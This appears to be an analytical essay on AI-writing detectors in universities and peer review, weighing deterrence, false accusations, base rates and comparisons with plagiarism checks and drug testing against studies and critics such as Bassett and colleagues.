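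In the model, a detector can push honest writers into using an LLM only by wrongly flagging their prose. Someone who uses no LLM and passes the detector has no reason to change, because honest writing is as good an option as before and no other option has improved. An accurate detector could still push someone who already uses an LLM a little into using it more.

A detector can also make writing worse. Some writers would use an LLM because it has better ideas than they do, and a detector may lead them to write papers that have fewer stock phrases but are duller. Others may add typos to look human. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that such writers can exist, but not how common they are. Their model also assumes that writers know exactly what triggers the detector, which few do.

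In the model, the feature that the detector penalises never becomes more common, whether LLM use rises or falls. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this pattern in abstracts of computer science preprints from 2013 to 2025. Far more style words rose and then fell in frequency between 2022 and 2025 than in earlier three-year periods. Authors may have learned to avoid words that readers associate with ChatGPT, or newer LLMs may use them less. Either way, a drop in flagged texts is poor evidence that LLM use has fallen.

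### Directing scarce attention

A detector can be useful even if it deters nobody. Suppose a lecturer has 200 essays, 20 of them LLM-written, and time to talk to 20 students. If the lecturer chose students at random, about two of them would have used an LLM. A detector that catches 90% of LLM-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 20 essays, 18 of them correctly.

Some instructors already use detectors to decide which work needs a closer look, according to *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026), a study of forum posts. One wrote that two detectors had flagged a text, and that the cheating "jumps off the page even without the detector". That instructor might have been less sure without the flags. The University of Sydney raises the opposite worry, that a detector gives staff a false sense of security about the essays it doesn't flag.

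The lecturer can reduce both problems by adding ten randomly chosen students and having a colleague lead the conversations without knowing which students the detector flagged. The colleague then has less reason to take a nervous answer as a sign of guilt. Over several terms, the conversations with randomly chosen students would also give some idea of how much the detector misses. However, they add ten conversations each time, and a busy department may not have time for them.

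### Counting without accusing anyone

Universities can also use detectors to find out how common LLM-written work is. A department where LLMs write 2% of essays can probably keep its coursework, while one where they write 40% should change it soon. To make this estimate, a department doesn't need to know which students used LLMs, and it can correct the total for the detector's expected errors.

The strongest objection is that the count will become less reliable as people learn to avoid being flagged. It will also include students who used an LLM only in ways their lecturer allowed, because the detector measures wording. A department can reduce the first problem by removing names from the essays, running the detector after marks are final and promising not to act on any individual result. Students then have little reason to disguise their work for the survey, although those who fear a detector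 elsewhere may still do so. The promise has to be credible, because a file of flagged essays will tempt somebody to look up the names.

### What a check tells people

People have reasons to obey rules besides avoiding penalties. In Rizzolli and Stanca's second study, 11 of 72 students refused to steal even though stealing could never leave them with less money than honesty. A visible check might support that attitude by showing that the community takes its rule seriously. The NeurIPS chairs similarly described their policy as an attempt to start building the norms that peer review will need, and they expect records of how authors used AI to become standard.

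If a university allows grammar help but investigates students for using it, students will reasonably conclude that the written rule isn't the real one. Rizzolli and Stanca suggest that punishing people who obeyed a rule might weaken the rule by contradicting it. They tested for this effect in experiments and didn't find it, though wrongful fines increased theft in other ways.

Labels can also change how people read and how much they trust others. In *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*, Requarth reports that Marc Watkins, who teaches writing at the University of Mississippi, had Pangram label every post in his social media feeds for a week. Watkins stopped reading the posts and looked at the labels instead, and he ended the week trusting people less. This is one person's experience, but it is the opposite of what Substack hopes its check will do. A private check with a clear written rule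 is less likely to have this effect than a label on every post.

### The case against any use in education

The most thorough argument against detectors is *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026), written by seven people who work in Australian education. They argue that schools and universities should not use AI detectors at all, and their objections would apply even to a very accurate detector.

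Their basic complaint is that nobody can check a detector's verdict. Spam filters and medical tests also deal in probabilities, but Bassett and colleagues say that people can verify those results independently. When a detector flags a student's essay, there is no original to compare it with. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* adds that even finding a prompt that makes an LLM reproduce the essay would prove nothing, because an LLM can be made to output any text. Bassett and colleagues also say that tests on old essays don't settle the matter, since today's students read a lot of AI prose and may have started to write like it.

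An accused student therefore can't rebut the charge, because they can't show that an LLM did not write the text. They may have no drafts, and AI agents can fake drafts. Bassett and colleagues insist that missing drafts and silence should never count against a student under investigation.

They also think that most supporting evidence only repeats the original suspicion. After a detector flags an essay, a marker may look for em dashes or the word "delve" and predictably find some. They compare running more detectors to asking a group of phrenologists for a diagnosis. If the essay is better than the student's earlier work, the marker may treat the improvement as suspicious, even though teaching is meant to produce improvement. Even a confession may come from pressure. Their title refers to a process like this, in which every result counts against the student.

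Much of this is right, especially about style. But Bassett and colleagues overstate their case when they say that no combination of detector results, style, missing drafts, confessions under pressure and other signs on their list can make misconduct more likely than not. A human could have written any given text, and almost any circumstantial evidence could have an innocent explanation, but the standard of proof depends on what probably happened.

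Their argument about base rates has a similar gap. They conclude that nobody can know how far to trust a flag, because nobody knows how many papers are AI-written. But a university that knows the detector's error rates on its own students' work can estimate that number from how many papers are flagged.

Their point about changing prose bears on that condition. A university could test it by running the detector on essays that students typed this year in a supervised room without internet access. If the detector flags almost none of them, students haven't absorbed enough AI style to cause many false positives. If it flags 3%, the test on old essays was misleading. Exam essays are more hurried than coursework, so this isn't a perfect control, but it would answer most of the objection.

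Even if 99% of flags are right, none of this gives a wrongly flagged student a way to rebut one. That is a good reason not to punish anyone on a flag alone, but it doesn't rule out using one to start a conversation. Bassett and colleagues accept that a teacher may ask students to discuss their work as part of an assessment, and may fail those who refuse. A university can hold such discussions without accusing anyone of misconduct.

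### Who gets caught

Bassett and colleagues also imagine a detector that never flags human writing. It correctly flags 23 of 50 lab reports but misses 11 that are entirely AI-generated. The 23 students face misconduct charges, while the 11 students it missed get marks for work they didn't do. They argue that such a detector mostly identifies students who lack skill with AI or can't afford better tools.

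*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested detectors on abstracts of published papers. Pangram flagged 64–80% of lightly edited texts and GPTZero 38–49%, but both missed nearly all the humanised ones. Under those conditions, a student who asks an LLM to tidy some sentences is more likely to be flagged than one who generates the whole essay and disguises it. Other tests gave better results. The NeurIPS chairs saw no flags on ten lightly edited passages, and Pangram caught nearly all the humanised text in Jabarian and Imas's comparison. The results evidently depend on the texts, the tools and what the tester counts as a flag.

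Most enforcement catches careless people more often than careful ones. Police catch more clumsy burglars than skilled ones, and that isn't usually a reason to ignore burglary. Uneven enforcement is more unfair if escaping depends on money, or if the people caught did something less serious than those who escape. A university can address the second problem by penalising only work written entirely by AI, but it will still miss the students who disguise it well.

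Even when a detector is right about whether AI wrote the words, readers learn little about how the person did the work. A student who takes the argument from an LLM but writes every sentence will normally pass. Conversely, Requarth describes the writer Emma Klint, who uses AI for everything she publishes because she has a poor working memory and English isn't her first language. Klint says that talking to an AI helps her recover thoughts she would otherwise lose. A perfectly accurate detector would flag her posts, but a reader who cares about the thinking behind them would learn nothing useful from the flag. Requarth expects that if Substack used such flags to show posts to fewer people, it would hide writers like Klint while less scrupulous ones edited their text to avoid being flagged.

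Bassett and colleagues want universities to spend their effort on assessment instead. Detectors may well delay this, because buying a licence is easier than designing a new course. But there is little evidence either way, and using a detector led Reagle to abandon marked reading responses. Nicholson (2025), a teacher writing for Pangram's website, argues in *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* that detection makes it easier for teachers to allow AI in their classes, because they can then limit how students use it.

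### Honest people who change how they write

Polinsky and Shavell mention that mistaken enforcement can also lead people who obey the law to take excessive precautions against wrongful penalties, or to give up a useful activity altogether. For example, a driver who fears an unfair fine may drive very slowly on an empty road. Similarly, a writer who fears being falsely flagged may change how they write.

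In an essay for the Stanford Humanities Center, a writer describes using GPTZero to "humanize" a text it had flagged. The new version passed as 100% human but lost the parallel sentences the writer had worked to preserve, and some of its clipped phrases blurred the meaning. To Vima's *Students are humanizing their writing by putting it through AI* quotes a Fordham University student who runs every paper through detectors before handing it in. Her professor's detector still flagged a sentence that hers had passed, and she had to explain in person that she wrote it.

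Techdirt (2026) reports that an honest student who was falsely accused then subscribed to several AI services and studied how detection works. The student decided not to tell other professors, for fear of looking guilty. Students in *Accused* had the same worry in 2023, and one asked how to explain checking an essay with a detector "if I'm not guilty".

These are individual stories, and nobody seems to have measured how much worse honest writing has become. But the worry is common. *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a YouGov poll in which three-quarters of UK students who use AI said they felt stressed about being wrongly flagged. Studiosity, a student support company, paid for the poll, and some respondents may have had reason to worry because they use AI.

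Changing style may not even work. Park and colleagues found that the same professional edits raised AI scores on some detectors and lowered them on others, so a writer who doesn't know which one a university uses can't know what to change. Detection companies may also profit from writers' attempts to avoid being flagged. A commenter on Jessica's post compared these companies to a protection racket, since honest authors have a reason to pay for a check before somebody else runs one. There is no evidence that any company keeps its error rate high to sell more checks. A university could remove the incentive by giving students free access to its own detector, but this would also let cheats test whether their edited text passes.

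Students respond to the error rate they think a detector has, which may be much higher than the real one. A university that has measured a low rate on its own students' work should publish it and explain what happens after a flag. Honest students would then have less reason to make their writing worse to avoid being flagged, and those who cheat would be less inclined to think that flags are random.

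### Plagiarism software, metal detectors and drug tests

Defenders of detectors often compare them with checks that people already accept. Plagiarism software is the closest such check in daily use and, like a detector, it gives a percentage that staff have to interpret. A high similarity score may come from quotations and a long bibliography, just as an AI flag may come from permitted editing.

Plagiarism software also seems to deter plagiarism. Tabach cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% between successive year groups after the software was introduced together with penalties. At the University of Botswana, plagiarism fell less, from 20.5% to 16.2%, after a warning about Turnitin. Differences between the year groups may explain part of the first drop, but the direction fits the deterrence formula.

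The Oxford e-Research Centre's *The question of AI detection* explains that plagiarism software matches a passage to text that exists elsewhere. A panel can compare the two texts and decide for itself without trusting the software. The student can point out quotation marks or show that the other text came later. Honest students also know they can stay safe by not copying. An AI flag comes with no source to check, and honest students have no equally clear way to avoid one. It is more like the suspicion that a student bought an essay, where there is often no source to show either. Universities investigate those cases by asking about the work.

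Nicholson reports that Pangram likes to compare its product to a metal detector, which leads to a search and not to an arrest. The comparison is fair to the detector, but a guard can search a traveller and know within a minute whether they have a knife. No comparable search can settle whether a flagged student used AI. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) makes a similar point about suspicious exam results, which raise the question of whether students had unauthorized help but aren't enough to settle it.

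Drug-testing laboratories set a threshold, accept that a cheap screening test will sometimes be wrong, and follow it with a more specific one. Poppy seeds can cause a positive test for opiates, much as grammar software can cause an AI flag. Random testing deters athletes because they don't know when they will be tested, and random checks on essays would deter students in the same way.

In drug testing, a follow-up test works because the laboratory can analyse the same urine by a different chemical method, and in elite sport it keeps a second sample that the athlete can have tested. A second style-based detector only examines the same words again. If the text has a watermark, testing for it is more like using a second method. Anti-doping rules also forbid the substance itself, whatever the athlete intended, so a confirmed result largely proves the offence. Many university rules are about how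 a student used an LLM, which no test of the wording can establish. Detectors are better suited to rules about who wrote the final text, such as that of the NeurIPS track.

Detecting AI prose is more like testing for testosterone than for most other banned drugs, because every athlete's body makes testosterone and every feature of AI prose also occurs in human prose. Anti-doping authorities therefore compare athletes' readings with their own earlier ones. A university can compare a student's essay with their earlier work, but a student's writing is supposed to change a great deal in three years. The comparison is most useful for spotting a very sudden change, or for clearing someone who has always written in the style the detector flags.

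### Disagreements that better evidence can't settle

Requarth separates the factual dispute about whether detectors work from the dispute over how much risk of false accusation to accept. He compares the detector Pangram to fingerprint analysis, which is less reliable than DNA testing but much more reliable than bite-mark analysis. In one of the better studies, fingerprint examiners made false matches about once in 1,000 comparisons. Courts accept fingerprint evidence, but they also allow cross-examination and appeals, which aren't available to someone accused on social media with a screenshot of a detector score.

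Several of the arguments above depend on facts that researchers could establish. They could measure how often a detector wrongly flags what people write today, and whether it repeatedly does so to the same people. They could also find out whether enforcement reduces LLM use or only leads people to hide it, and whether universities with detectors are slower to change their assessments.

People can agree on what a detection policy achieves and still disagree about whether to adopt it, because they weigh a wrongful accusation against an undetected breach differently. Suppose the university that investigates every flag receives 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them LLM-written, and correctly penalises 300 students but wrongly penalises nine. Leaving deterrence aside, someone who thinks a wrongful penalty is ten times as bad as a missed breach will support the policy, since nine wrongful penalties are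 as bad as 90 missed breaches and the policy catches 300. Someone who thinks a wrongful penalty is a hundred times as bad will oppose it, since the nine are then as bad as 900 missed breaches.

Legal systems face the same choice when they set a standard of proof. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the standard in common-law countries may give people the strongest incentive to behave well, while the higher standard in civil-law countries makes sense if avoiding errors matters more in itself. A university that asks only whether misconduct is more likely than not favours deterrence, perhaps unintentionally.

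Better procedures can narrow the disagreement without resolving it. If the university cut its wrongful penalties from nine to one and still caught 300 cheats, the person who counts a wrongful penalty as a hundred times worse would also support using the detector. A lighter penalty would help too, because a wrong decision would do less harm. Someone who believes no number of caught cheats can justify one wrongful penalty would still object. To be consistent, that person would also have to object to exam invigilators and plagiarism panels, who sometimes make mistakes too.
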